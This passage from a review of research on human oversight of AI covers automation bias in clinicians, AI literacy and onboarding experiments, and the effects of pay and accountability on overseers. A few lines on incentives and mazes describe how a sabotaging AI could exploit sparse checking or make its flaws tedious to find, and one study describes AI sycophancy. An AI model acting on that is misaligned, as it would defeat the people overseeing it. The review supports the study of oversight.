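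This is the closest any of these studies comes to measuring the effect of a course, and the course was about wounds rather than AI. But people chose whether to take it, so those who did may have been more interested in wounds or have treated more of them. Some of the "agreement" also has nothing to do with the AI, because a person who can't recognise the condition will sometimes give the same wrong answer without its advice.

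Most other studies also suggest that wrong AI advice affects experts less. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong feedback reduced accuracy by 9.6% among radiography students and by 4.3% among qualified radiographers. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a scoping review, found that experts and more self-confident people were less likely to follow incorrect advice. An exception is a cardiology experiment cited by Kücking and colleagues, in which wrong diagnoses significantly reduced the accuracy of both experts and non-experts.

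Nearly all of this evidence concerns commission errors. Sánchez describes one study of omission errors, in which ten professional breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. When the AI failed to mark a cancer, the readers' median detection rate was 39%, compared with 71% for the same cancers without the prompts. The study is small, but it suggests that professional readers, like Skitka's students, are prone to omission errors.

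Resisting wrong advice isn't always a sign of good judgement either. The dermatologists in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* resisted it mainly because they were reluctant to change their answers at all. When they started with the right answer and the AI disagreed, they kept their answer 85.6% of the time, compared with 64.6% in Chanda and colleagues' study. But when they were wrong and the AI was right, they changed their answer only 10% of the time, compared with 64.3% for the doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study.

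### Learning from what happens to patients

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether doctors learn which AI advice to distrust by seeing how their patients fare. In the first experiment, 105 doctors, with an average of 13 years of experience, treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The labels were meaningless because, in both groups, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it.

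After each decision, the doctor learned whether the patient had recovered. The doctors gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. At the end, they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second. The correct rating was 50 for both groups, the difference between the recovery rates with and without the drug.

So the doctors were about right on the patients the AI had labelled less sensitive, but too optimistic about those it had labelled "highly sensitive". A likely reason is that following the labels kept them from seeing evidence against the labels. They treated about 27 of these 30 patients, so they saw what happened without the drug in only about three. In a second experiment, the drug had no effect, and the doctors failed to realise it.

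This seems to contradict the Berlin simulator experiments, where a single failure made people check more carefully, but those operators knew at once that the aid had made a mistake. The doctors could not tell from any single patient that the AI's labels were wrong. To find out, they had to compare recovery rates across dozens of patients, and sometimes withhold the drug from a patient the AI had recommended treating. Prior experience gave them no advantage either, because the disease was invented. Ordinary work may therefore teach overseers little about an AI's mistakes, even when they learn the outcome of every case.

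### A signal beside each case

A hospital could have the software mark the advice most likely to be bad, instead of teaching doctors to recognise it. Dratsch suggested this in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), along with teaching people how the system produces its advice and making them feel accountable for their decisions.

The Lahore group designed a second trial to test such a signal. Its registry entry, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gives the plan but no results. The doctors again have AI training and diagnose six cases, but this time they all receive AI advice containing errors in three of them. Half of the doctors see only the advice. The rest also see ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical datasets and a coloured signal for each case.

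Three AI models set the colour by rating their confidence in the recommendation. The signal is red if their average confidence is lower than ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it is higher but below 100%, and green only if all three are completely confident. Because both groups receive wrong and right recommendations, the trial can test whether the signals also discourage doctors from following correct advice. It can't measure the effect of the training, because all participants have had it.

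Unlike training, a signal like this doesn't require the doctor to learn or remember anything. It appears when the doctor needs it and doesn't fade after six months, but it helps only while it is on the screen and only as far as it is accurate. It also differs from a general warning such as Skitka's "Verify" prompt, which didn't indicate which instructions to doubt. *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, a randomised trial with 186 medical students, tested a similarly general notice and found that it failed.

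Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, measured how a confidence display affects pharmacists' responses to good and bad AI advice. Thirty pharmacists compared photographs of filled pill bottles with a reference image. Each checked 100 bottles alone and 100 with an AI's help. For a randomly chosen half of the pharmacists, the AI also displayed a chart of the probabilities it assigned to possible identifications of the pill.

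| Pharmacist's decision was right when | No AI | AI alone | AI with confidence chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong pills, AI advised rejecting (22 bottles) | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Wrong pills, AI advised accepting (2 bottles) | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Right pills, AI advised accepting (60 bottles) | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Right pills, AI advised rejecting (16 bottles) | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |

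The figures without AI are averages over all bottles with wrong or right pills. Lester and colleagues conclude that the chart protected pharmacists against advice to approve the wrong drug, the most dangerous kind of mistake. But each pharmacist saw only two such cases. With 15 pharmacists in each group, the difference between 76.7% and 83.3% is two decisions out of 30 (23 right compared with 25).

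The chart also led pharmacists to reject more correctly filled bottles. They rejected 5.9% of those that the AI had rightly advised accepting, compared with 0.8% without the chart. Across all the advice, the published figures imply that the chart raised the share of wrong advice that pharmacists overruled from about 81% to 86%, and the share of right advice they overruled from about 2.8% to 5.4%. Their ability to tell right advice from wrong, measured by d′, was about 2.8 without the chart and 2.7 with it. So the chart seems to have made pharmacists more suspicious of the advice without making them better at judging it. They decided faster with it in most situations, though, and a pharmacy might accept some extra checks to stop one dangerous bottle.

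A more basic weakness of confidence signals is that an AI can be confident and wrong. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts classified blood cells and were shown an AI's predictions and uncertainty scores. They still agreed with its wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. The researchers had chosen half of the wrong predictions because the AI had reported low uncertainty, so the scores wrongly suggested that these predictions were reliable.

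The signals in the second Lahore trial may work better there than they would in a hospital. The researchers insert the errors on purpose, and another model may easily detect that an altered recommendation doesn't fit the case. When a model makes its own mistake, the models rating the advice may make the same error and rate it highly. A doctor who has learned to check less carefully after a green signal would then be worse off than one who had never seen it.

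### The experiment nobody has run

No trial seems to have randomly assigned clinicians to training or no training and then tested them on wrong AI advice. The nearest trials randomised something other than training. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* randomised access to a language model among 60 doctors, all of whom had received AI training. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, randomised the explanations given to 111 medical students. Misleading explanations significantly reduced the students' accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation.

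The missing trial would need four groups, with trained and untrained doctors each receiving either sound or flawed advice. It would test whether the gap in performance between doctors given sound advice and those given flawed advice is smaller among trained doctors. Measuring a difference between two gaps takes many more people than measuring one gap. The Lahore researchers planned their first trial for 50 doctors, enough to detect a gap of 8 points. On the same assumptions, a trial would need about 260 doctors to detect that a course had cut the gap from 14 points to 7.

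## Experiments that teach people where an AI goes wrong

Researchers outside medicine have come closer to the trial that nobody has run with doctors. They have taught some people about an AI system and others little or nothing, then tested how both groups handled its mistakes. Some of this teaching is general AI literacy, which covers what AI systems are, how they work and that they make mistakes. Another kind, onboarding, teaches people the kinds of cases in which one particular system tends to be wrong. A lawyer might learn in a literacy course that chatbots invent citations, and in onboarding that her firm's chatbot is reliable on contracts but poor on recent tax cases.

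### A short text about ChatGPT

In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly gave Estonian pupils in their last year of school one of two texts to read. The shorter text only introduced ChatGPT and its strengths. The longer one also explained how ChatGPT predicts text, how to use it wisely, and what mistakes it makes, with screenshots of real examples. The pupils then did eight maths puzzles, each with a recommendation from ChatGPT. Four recommendations were wrong but looked trustworthy at first. Pupils who rejected a recommendation had to choose from four other answers.

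| | Longer text (19 pupils) | Shorter text (17 pupils) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted wrong recommendations | 48.7% | 55.9% |
| Rejected right recommendations | 36.8% | 19.1% |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| Criterion, c | 0.15 | 0.51 |

The last two rows are calculated from the group averages, counting rejection of a wrong recommendation as a catch and rejection of a right one as a false alarm. The lesson seems to have made pupils more suspicious without making them better at telling good advice from bad. Only the rise in false alarms was statistically significant.

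Puppart and Aru doubt that the text made pupils generally averse to ChatGPT, because pupils would then have accepted less wrong advice too. But they did accept slightly less, and the study was too small to rule out a bigger change. The seven-point difference has a margin of error of about 20 points either way, so the text might have helped a lot or done some harm. The analysis also left out five pupils who skimmed the longer text in under 30 seconds, which if anything probably made the text look more effective.

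Across both groups, pupils rejected wrong advice 69 times, and they then chose the right answer only 22 times (32%), when guessing would have given 25%. So in most of these cases they had not solved the puzzle. They may have spotted a flaw in ChatGPT's reasoning or just had a bad feeling about it. Taking longer didn't clearly help, because slower pupils accepted less wrong advice but also rejected more of the right advice.

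Earlier experiments had gone better, according to Puppart and Aru's summary. In 2021, Chiang and Yin found that a short text warning people that an AI performs worse on unfamiliar data significantly reduced their reliance on it when it was wrong. In 2023, Morrill and Noetel reported that a five-minute text made people less likely to accept bad advice and less likely to reject good advice. Those studies used simulated AI systems rather than ChatGPT, which people may trust differently. Chiang and Yin's warning was also about a specific kind of case, so it was closer to onboarding than to a general lesson. Code reviewers likewise found far more security flaws when told to look for them.

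People don't always use what they know about how a system works. In *Misplaced Trust* (2020), people followed a wrong machine-learning recommendation even though they could usually do the task alone, had information showing that the system's confidence was very low, and had the expertise to understand that information.

### Two hours of practice

A longer course with practice did better. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) gave French pupils aged 13 to 15 a two-hour workshop on how language models work and fail. The pupils discussed faulty answers as a class. In small groups, they then predicted whether a prompt would produce a good answer, tried it, judged the result and revised the prompt if necessary. Two days later, they solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half the prompts left out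 information the chatbot needed.

Pupils who had attended the workshop accepted 51.5% of the incomplete prompts, against 66.7% for those who had not. They accepted complete prompts nearly as often as the other pupils did (74.4% against 79.2%). These figures give a d′ of about 0.6 with the workshop and 0.4 without it, so the workshop seems to have made pupils more discerning as well as more suspicious. But the drop in acceptance was not statistically significantly larger for incomplete prompts than for complete ones.

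The results from after the chatbot had answered are more relevant to overseers. When pupils had accepted an incomplete prompt, those who had attended the workshop asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the other pupils. The workshop pupils' judgements of whether the answer was correct also rightly depended more on whether the prompt had been complete, and their final answers were modestly better. The workshop had not used these science problems, so the pupils were applying what they had learned to new tasks, at least over two days.

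The school's timetable, rather than random assignment, decided which classes attended the workshop. Another 27 pupils attended but missed the test. The 76 who did both may have differed from the 40 in the comparison group in ways that nobody measured.

Clerc and colleagues also found that pupils' answers to questionnaires about AI and their own thinking did not reliably predict how they handled the chatbot. This is a reason to be cautious about courses supported mainly by surveys. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who played the part of a language model in training then rated their AI literacy significantly higher than a comparison group did, but this doesn't show that they would catch more mistakes. The Estonian pupils also felt better informed about how to use ChatGPT after reading a text that had no clear benefit.

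### How onboarding finds and teaches weak spots

People who are told that an AI makes mistakes still have to work out where it makes them. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that automatically finds an AI's weak spots and turns them into lessons. In one test, people judged whether a blurred photograph of a road contained a traffic light, with an AI's prediction to help them.

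The method starts with photographs whose right answers are known. Twenty-five people judged photographs alone and then with the AI. Their answers showed where people did better than the AI, where they did worse, and when they tended to use its answer. For each photograph, the best policy is to use the AI's answer if the AI is right and the person is wrong.

A rule about one photograph is no use to anyone, so the method looks for groups of similar ones. Another model converts each photograph into a list of numbers, which acts as a position on a map where similar scenes lie close together. The algorithm then searches for a region of the map where one simple rule, either "use the AI" or "ignore the AI", would prevent the most mistakes:

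gain = mistakes people make there now − mistakes they would make by following the rule

Suppose people make 30 mistakes on 100 photographs of empty roads at night, and the AI makes 15. Following the rule "use the AI" there would mean 15 fewer mistakes. Teaching people about a region where the AI often fails therefore doesn't help if they already ignore the AI there, or if they would do no better alone. The algorithm gives priority to regions that are neither very small nor very large, and where the same policy is best for most of the photographs. After finding a region, it assumes people will follow the rule there and looks for the next one.

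The regions are areas on a map, so a language model has to describe them in words. It reads captions of 15 photographs from inside a region and five from outside, then writes a description. The algorithm looks for photographs that don't fit, such as one outside the region that closely matches the description, and the language model revises the description. In one example, the first description was of highways at night in all kinds of weather. After a caption about a busy city street at night, the model changed it to clear, uncongested highways at night.

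People get one lesson on each region. They judge a photograph from the region with the AI's help and find out whether they and the AI were right. They then see the region's description and rule, how accurate people and the AI are there, and more photographs from it. At the end they repeat the lessons they got wrong. Mozannar and colleagues supply the descriptions because of their earlier study, which asked people to work them out from examples. Only half of the participants got them right, and those who did performed significantly better.

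### Better on traffic lights, no better on exam questions

Mozannar and colleagues tested the lessons on traffic lights and on multiple-choice questions from academic subjects, where the AI was GPT-3.5. Everyone, including people who had no lessons, first saw a card with general information about the AI and its accuracy, so the comparison measures what the lessons added to that information.

| Share of right answers | Traffic lights | Multiple-choice questions |
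|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with the AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| People with the AI, after the lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| The same, with the rule shown beside each case | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| Rule shown beside each case, but no lessons | 81.4% | 69.8% |

On traffic lights, the lessons raised accuracy by 5.4 percentage points (p = 0.042 after correction for multiple comparisons). People who had the lessons did better than people alone or the AI alone, and they took about six seconds per photograph instead of eight. On the multiple-choice questions, the lessons made no difference. Showing people the rules without lessons seemed to make their answers to these questions worse and slower, though the drop in accuracy was not statistically significant after the same correction.

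Mozannar and colleagues suggest that the lessons failed on the questions because the AI was so much better than the people, and because GPT-3.5's explanations sometimes admitted that it was unsure. The gap in ability seems a good explanation, because someone who learns that the AI is weak on a subject still needs a better answer, and these people got barely half the questions right on their own. The Estonian pupils had the same problem when they rejected ChatGPT's advice but picked another wrong answer. Knowing the AI's weak spots would help an overseer who can refer doubtful cases to a specialist more than one who has to settle them alone.

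Another group had simpler lessons on traffic lights, with examples and feedback but no descriptions of regions, and with regions chosen by a different method. They scored 80.4%, not significantly better than people who had no lessons and about two points below people who had the full lessons. Mozannar and colleagues take the lack of a significant improvement as a sign that their own regions taught people something beyond familiarity with the task, but the two-point gap could easily be chance.

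The published results also don't separate accepting wrong advice from rejecting right advice, so it isn't clear that the lessons helped people catch more of the AI's errors. People pressed the button to use the AI's answer for 25.5% of photographs after the lessons, compared with 16.5% without them, so some or all of the gain in accuracy may have come from accepting good advice they would otherwise have ignored.

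### When training makes people follow the AI

Relying more on an AI does harm if the AI is wrong. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues gave management consultants a business problem that GPT tended to get wrong (*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, first circulated in 2023). The consultants had to use interview comments and financial data to write a memo recommending what to do. Some worked without AI, some had GPT, and some had GPT and an overview of how to write prompts for it.

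According to MIT Sloan, compared with consultants without AI, those who had GPT alone scored 13 percentage points lower on correctness, and those who also had a training overview scored 24 points lower. The training therefore seems to have nearly doubled the drop. Dell'Acqua told MIT Sloan that people would "kind of switch off their brains and follow what AI recommends".

That could explain why both groups did badly, but not why the trained group did worse. Perhaps an overview of how to get good results leads people to expect good results. It would then have the opposite effect to failure exposure, much like routine practice with an aid that never fails. Or better prompts may have produced fuller, more convincing memos that were still wrong, which made the error harder for the trained consultants to catch. These explanations call for different remedies, and researchers could tell them apart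 by training one group in prompting and then showing everyone the same wrong memo. If the trained group still accepted it more often, the training must have changed the people and not just the AI's output.

A later experiment supports the idea that training in prompting changes the output. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026), 60 people ranked items in survival problems, first alone and then with an AI assistant. They did this before and after training in prompting, which was either general or focused on sycophancy, an AI's tendency to agree with its user. People who started with worse rankings got worse advice, because the AI partly copied their reasoning. The training significantly improved the advice by reducing this copying, but users' errors still appeared in it.

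This complicates the advice to reach one's own answer before consulting an AI. If an overseer reaches a wrong answer and types it into the chatbot, the chatbot may repeat the mistake, and its agreement would look like a second opinion. It would be safer to write the answer down where the AI can't see it.

People can learn to write prompts without becoming less careful. Clerc and colleagues' workshop taught prompting too, and its pupils questioned poor answers more often. They had also practised judging answers and deciding what to do about bad ones. In a course meant to improve oversight, lessons in getting better results from the AI can at best partly replace practice at finding its mistakes.

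### Graders who regraded everything

Training of either kind assumes that overseers know what their job is. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked 12 people with grading experience in psychology or computer science to oversee an AI that had marked student tests. The participants had 20 minutes to check two exercises with 41 answers each, or about 15 seconds per answer.

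Most participants began by marking every answer themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's. Afterwards they said that this was inefficient and that they could not have finished. One participant knew that the job was to oversee the AI, but slipped back into old grading habits because the answers were laid out like an exam. They were all qualified to mark these tests, but they had not learned how to choose which marks to check when they couldn't check them all.

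After thinking about it, the groups proposed checking only some of the tests, such as those with unusual answers and those with full marks or none, because they expected the AI to do worse there. One group wanted to look for students whom the AI had wrongly failed. Others considered checking whatever was easiest or most fun. The choice determines which errors an overseer can find, since someone who reads only failed tests won't discover that the AI gives full marks to nonsense.

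The participants had no evidence that the AI did worse on extreme marks, and they wanted information about its strengths and weaknesses. One said that knowing more about the system would have made it easier to switch from grading to overseeing. Onboarding could give overseers a tested list of the AI's weaknesses, so they could spend their 20 minutes on those instead of spreading the time over 82 answers or relying on a hunch.

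The workshops were meant to gather ideas for designing software, and Faas and colleagues did not measure how many grading errors people caught. Regrading everything might catch the most errors if there were time for it. None of the participants had used AI for grading before, so a few weeks in the job might have taught them to be selective. But the study suggests that an organisation can't assume its best graders, programmers or lawyers will know how to oversee AI.

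### When the model changes

A list of weak spots applies only to the model it was made for. Gaube and colleagues point out that a system's performance can change over time and that developers are releasing new systems faster. Mozannar and colleagues' lessons on multiple-choice questions described the subjects where GPT-3.5 was weak, and OpenAI has long since replaced that model.

Teaching people where an AI goes wrong can be worse than not teaching them if the AI then changes. Suppose an AI gets 60% of tax questions right and an overseer working alone gets 75%, so the overseer learns to ignore it on tax. If a new version gets 90% right, an overseer who still ignores it makes 15 more mistakes per 100 questions than someone who accepts every answer. Conversely, if the old version was strong on contracts and the new one is weak, overseers who learned to trust it there will accept bad advice.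 Nobody seems to have tested this by training people on one model and then giving them its successor. But the reader of AI-written articles who took slang as a sign of a human author missed most of the articles a newer model wrote, which suggests the harm could be large.

When the model changes, an organisation can update the lessons without starting again, because Mozannar and colleagues' method writes them automatically and the record of how well people do without the AI stays valid. It would still have to run the new model on the same cases, check how people use its answers, search for new regions and teach them. It would also have to persuade overseers to drop the old rules, which may be harder than teaching new ones.

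The method needs more examples with known answers as models improve, because it needs enough mistakes to find a pattern. The traffic-light AI was wrong about 21% of the time, so it would make about 210 errors on 1,000 photographs. A model that is wrong 1% of the time would make only ten, far too few to divide into regions. Finding 210 errors would take about 21,000 labelled photographs, and the next version of the model might be released before the labelling was finished.

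General habits should remain useful after a change of model more than knowledge of one model's weak spots does. Asking a follow-up question when an answer is incomplete doesn't depend on which model wrote it, and the pupils in Clerc and colleagues' study applied what they had learned to problems they had not practised. Overseers could also check a few randomly chosen outputs in the areas where they have learned to trust the AI, since they would otherwise look there last if its weak spots changed.

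## Experiments with pay and accountability

Knowing where an AI tends to go wrong helps only if the overseer makes the effort to look there. Some overseers miss flaws they could find, as some developers in Braz and colleagues' study did until the researchers warned them of a vulnerability. Pay and accountability can help only with flaws that overseers would find by trying harder, not with those they lack the skill to see.

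### When a check is worth the trouble

An overseer deciding whether to check an output properly can compare what the check is likely to save with what it costs. Checking is worthwhile if:

chance of a flaw × chance that the check finds it × loss avoided > cost of the check

Suppose a proper check takes five minutes of an employee's time, which costs $5 at $60 an hour, and finds 60% of flaws. Suppose also that each missed flaw costs $500.

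| | Flaws in 10% of outputs | Flaws in 0.1% of outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Average saving per check | $30 | $0.30 |
| Cost per check | $5 | $5 |
| Loss per flaw at which checking breaks even | $83 | $8,333 |

At an error rate of 10%, each check saves an average of six times what it costs. At 0.1%, it makes more sense to accept every output without checking it, unless a flaw would cost more than $8,333. Training hardly changes this, because a course that raised the catch rate from 60% to 90% would raise the average saving per check from 30 cents to 45 cents. False alarms add about $1 to the cost of each check if the overseer wrongly flags 5% of sound outputs and each false alarm costs $20 to sort out.

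Checking may be worthwhile for the organisation but not for the overseer, so an overseer who skips checks isn't necessarily lazy. Suppose a flaw would cost the organisation $50,000. Even at an error rate of 0.1%, each check saves it an average of $30. But if the only consequence for the overseer is a reprimand that they would pay $500 to avoid, each check is worth an average of 30 cents to them, for five minutes of dull work. A bonus, or having to justify decisions, can narrow this gap by giving the overseer more to gain or lose.

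The calculation also relies on past error rates, which are a poor predictor of sabotage. A saboteur who knows that nobody checks can wait for the output where a flaw would do the most damage.

### Less effort with a better AI

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* presents a formal model in which a more accurate AI can lead to worse decisions. In a simplified version, a recruiter can always judge an applicant correctly by working through the application, but minds that effort a fifth as much as making a wrong decision. The recruiter therefore does the work only if following the AI would carry more than a 20% risk of error. If the AI is right 75% of the time, the recruiter does the work and gets every decision right. If it is right 85% of the time, the recruiter follows it and gets 15% of decisions wrong. This choice is sensible for the recruiter, but an employer who cares only about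 accuracy would be better off with the less accurate AI.

To test the idea, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to choose which of 44 applicants to interview for a job that needed mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey of adult skills, so he knew how good each applicant was at maths. He randomly assigned recruiters to work with no AI or with one of three AIs that differed in accuracy. Those with an AI knew roughly how accurate it was, and all recruiters practised on the first 12 applications with feedback. Everyone could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy, on top of an average hourly rate of about $40.

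| Last 32 applications | No AI | AI right 75% of the time | AI right 85% of the time | AI always right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |
| Right decisions | 72% | 75% | 74% | 85% |

These figures come from the published regression estimates, which adjust for differences between recruiters.

Recruiters spent about 60% longer on each application with the worse AI than with the better one. They didn't open significantly more sections of the applications, so they presumably spent the extra time reading or thinking. Recruiters with the better AI took about as long as recruiters with no AI, so "falling asleep" isn't quite the right description. The recruiters with the worse AI were unusual in working harder than everyone else.

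Their extra work achieved little. The one-point gap in right decisions between recruiters using the two imperfect AIs could easily be chance (p = 0.52). Dell'Acqua's conclusion that the better AI made recruiters less accurate depends on a ten-point score that also counts how confident they were. On that score, recruiters averaged about 7.4 with the worse AI and 7.2 with the better one, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

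The 53% agreement with the worse AI is also oddly low. A recruiter who ignored that AI and was right 72% of the time would still agree with it about 61% of the time if their mistakes were unrelated to the AI's. The figure for the flawless AI is easier to interpret because the 15% of decisions in which recruiters overruled it were all false alarms.

Collins (2024) criticises the experiment in *Human-AI collaboration*. He points out that the better AI alone would have been right 85% of the time, so the employer should have removed the recruiters from this task instead of trying to keep them alert. He also notes that, besides the accuracy figures, the recruiters read that the better AI had performed "very well" and the worse one "well", so they may have been responding to the praise. He doubts that a repeat of the experiment would again find a difference in the recruiters' accuracy, but thinks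 the difference in their time and effort is more likely to reappear.

Since everyone had the same bonus, the experiment can't show whether paying more would have helped. It suggests that an accuracy bonus worth up to half an average hour's pay isn't enough to keep effort constant when the AI changes. There is also much less reason to check an AI that is right 99.9% of the time than one that is right 85% of the time.

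### A bonus for right answers

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) gave 114 people difficult mazes along with an AI's answer to each, which was sometimes wrong. Each person earned a bonus of one cent per correct maze in one half of the experiment and 50 cents in the other, in random order. People accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers when the bonus was higher. Because the bonus was for solving the maze, people who became suspicious and rejected good answers would have earned less.

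Half the participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze, which made mistakes easier to spot. On the scale Vasconcelos and colleagues used, the highlighting reduced acceptance of wrong answers by 2.47 (95% credible interval 1.72 to 3.36), while the fiftyfold bonus reduced it by 0.93 (0.41 to 1.46). The comparison is rough because the estimates come from separate models, but the highlighting seems to have had a larger effect than the bonus.

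A smaller experiment took this further by marking the route in blue wherever it went through a wall, so people could see the mistake at a glance. None of the 15 people who saw these markings accepted a wrong answer. So in the ordinary version, people accepted wrong answers because finding the mistake took work, not because they deferred to an AI they knew was wrong. An overseer can't expect this much help from a real system, because an AI that could mark its own mistakes so precisely could usually correct them. A saboteur would make the flaw as tedious to find as possible.

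Vasconcelos and colleagues put a price on the effort by repeatedly offering people a choice between working with the AI's bare answer for 100 credits, worth about ten cents, and working with an explanation for fewer credits. People gave up about 19 more credits, or roughly two cents, for a highlighted route than for a written explanation. These sums are tiny, but so are the payments in many online experiments. Participants in such studies may therefore miss some errors as much because of low pay as because of low ability, and an overseer with more at stake might do better.

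### Having to justify decisions

Making people answer for their decisions can also raise the stakes, without raising their pay. In an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), students on simulated flights had to justify their strategies and results. Cummings (2006) reports in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* that this reduced omission and commission errors and improved overall performance.

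The fall in omission errors is the more interesting result, because the training in Skitka's other work had reduced only commission errors. Omission errors may have fallen because someone who will have to explain the whole flight has to watch the gauges throughout, not only when an instruction appears.

In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance in a Visual Search Task?*, Shah and Bliss (2017) found a similar benefit among 52 students who had to tell friend from enemy in a simulated combat task. An automated aid was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among students who were made accountable. If the students were split evenly, each combination of aid and accountability had only 13 people, so the result needs repeating with a larger sample.

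In a flight simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and Heers, however, making some professional pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Perhaps pilots already feel responsible for their flying, so an experimenter can add little, while students in a laboratory start with almost nothing at stake.

Pilots who reported feeling accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation were significantly more likely to double-check it against other instruments and less likely to make errors. This is only a correlation, because the researchers could randomly assign accountability but not the feeling of it, so it doesn't show that making pilots feel more accountable would help. Conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check their instruments, or checking carefully may make pilots feel more responsible. The randomised part of the study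 directly tested whether a demand for accountability changes behaviour, and it found no clear effect.

Overseers often work without anyone watching, which could weaken the effect further. In *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, Wilkins (2019) notes that in earlier studies the researcher had been present as an authority figure. He had 40 people play a computer game with an automated partner, and told half of them to expect an interview afterwards and the other half that nobody was collecting data. The groups differed significantly in how many resources they shared and in both partners' scores, but not in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions or how demanding they found the game. Wilkins calls the results inconclusive.

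Whom people answer to also matters. Wilkins cites a review by Lerner and Tetlock, which found that accountability usually works best when people know about it before they decide and don't know what their audience thinks. In an earlier experiment by Tetlock, some people who expected to justify their views to someone with a different position thought about the question in more complex ways, but others shifted their views. An overseer who has to justify each rejection to a manager impatient to launch a product knows which answer the manager wants, and could approve more outputs as a result. It would be better for the overseer to answer to someone with no stake in the launch.

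### What to pay for

Paying for flags rewards suspicion unless false alarms cost the overseer something, so an employer can deduct money for each one. The overseer then gains by flagging an output if:

chance that it is flawed > deduction ÷ (deduction + reward)

An overseer who gets $10 for each flaw caught and loses $1 for each false alarm can expect to earn the most by flagging any output with more than a one in 11 chance of being flawed. With no deduction, the best strategy is to flag everything. If a missed flaw costs the organisation $500 and a false alarm costs it $20, the deduction should be a twenty-fifth of the reward, and the overseer should flag outputs with more than about a 4% chance of being flawed.

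Even a well-balanced bonus has little effect when real flaws are rare. At an error rate of 0.1%, someone who checked every output and caught 60% of the flaws would earn the reward about once in 1,700 outputs. The employer also can't deduct anything for flaws that nobody notices. Planted errors help with both problems, because the employer knows where they are and can choose how often they appear. If the employer planted errors in 2% of outputs, the same person would earn the reward about once in 80 outputs. But the overseer might then look mainly for the kinds of error that the employer plants, much as students in the Pennsylvania game learned to collect points without reading.

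Targets for speed can cancel out rewards for care. Suppose an overseer earns $1 for every output reviewed, and a skim takes one minute while a proper check takes six. Skimming pays $60 an hour and checking pays $10, so an accuracy bonus would have to add $50 an hour to make up the difference. A commentary in Tech Policy Press, *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop*, warns that a system may look successful because work gets done faster, even as people lose the vigilance they need to judge it. An organisation that introduces AI to save time will be tempted to set speed targets.

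### Flaws that effort can't find

A larger reward doesn't help if a check has no chance of finding the flaw. The people solving mazes could find the AI's mistakes by tracing the route, so paying them more could work. But a developer who doesn't know that MD5 is unsafe won't discover it by reading the code for longer, unless the reward persuades them to look it up. Extra effort may also lead to more false alarms, since someone determined to find a flaw may report things that are merely unfamiliar.

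Skill and incentives therefore work best together. Training makes each check more likely to find something, and so more worthwhile, while rewards motivate people to use what they have learned. An employer could find out whether its overseers lack skill or incentive by giving them all the same batch of outputs with planted errors, and offering a generous bonus and plenty of time to a randomly chosen half. If that half caught more errors without raising more false alarms, more effort or time could catch those extra errors. Errors that both halves missed would be better candidates for training.

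### When the reward stops

None of these experiments shows whether people keep checking after the reward ends. In Vasconcelos and colleagues' experiment, some participants had the 50-cent bonus first and then the one-cent bonus. But the main comparison combines them with people who had the bonuses in the opposite order, so it doesn't show whether careful habits outlasted the higher pay. Wilkins notes that nobody knows how long the effects of accountability last, and that most of the experiments seem to have been short.

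Overseers who learned a better way of checking while the bonus lasted might keep using it after it ends. If the bonus only made them try harder, there is little reason to expect the extra effort to continue, because the incentive for it is gone.

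## Field evidence from airport screening and phishing drills

Most of the experiments so far lasted a few hours, and the participants knew they were being tested. Airport screening and office email provide evidence on a larger scale. Screeners search X-ray images for hidden weapons, and office workers know that a few of their emails may come from criminals. In both cases the threat is rare and an adversary has disguised it, so these tasks resemble the search for sabotage more than most studies of AI errors do. For years, employers have also used planted examples to train people for both. The results look good for screening but mostly not for phishing.

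### False weapons in real luggage

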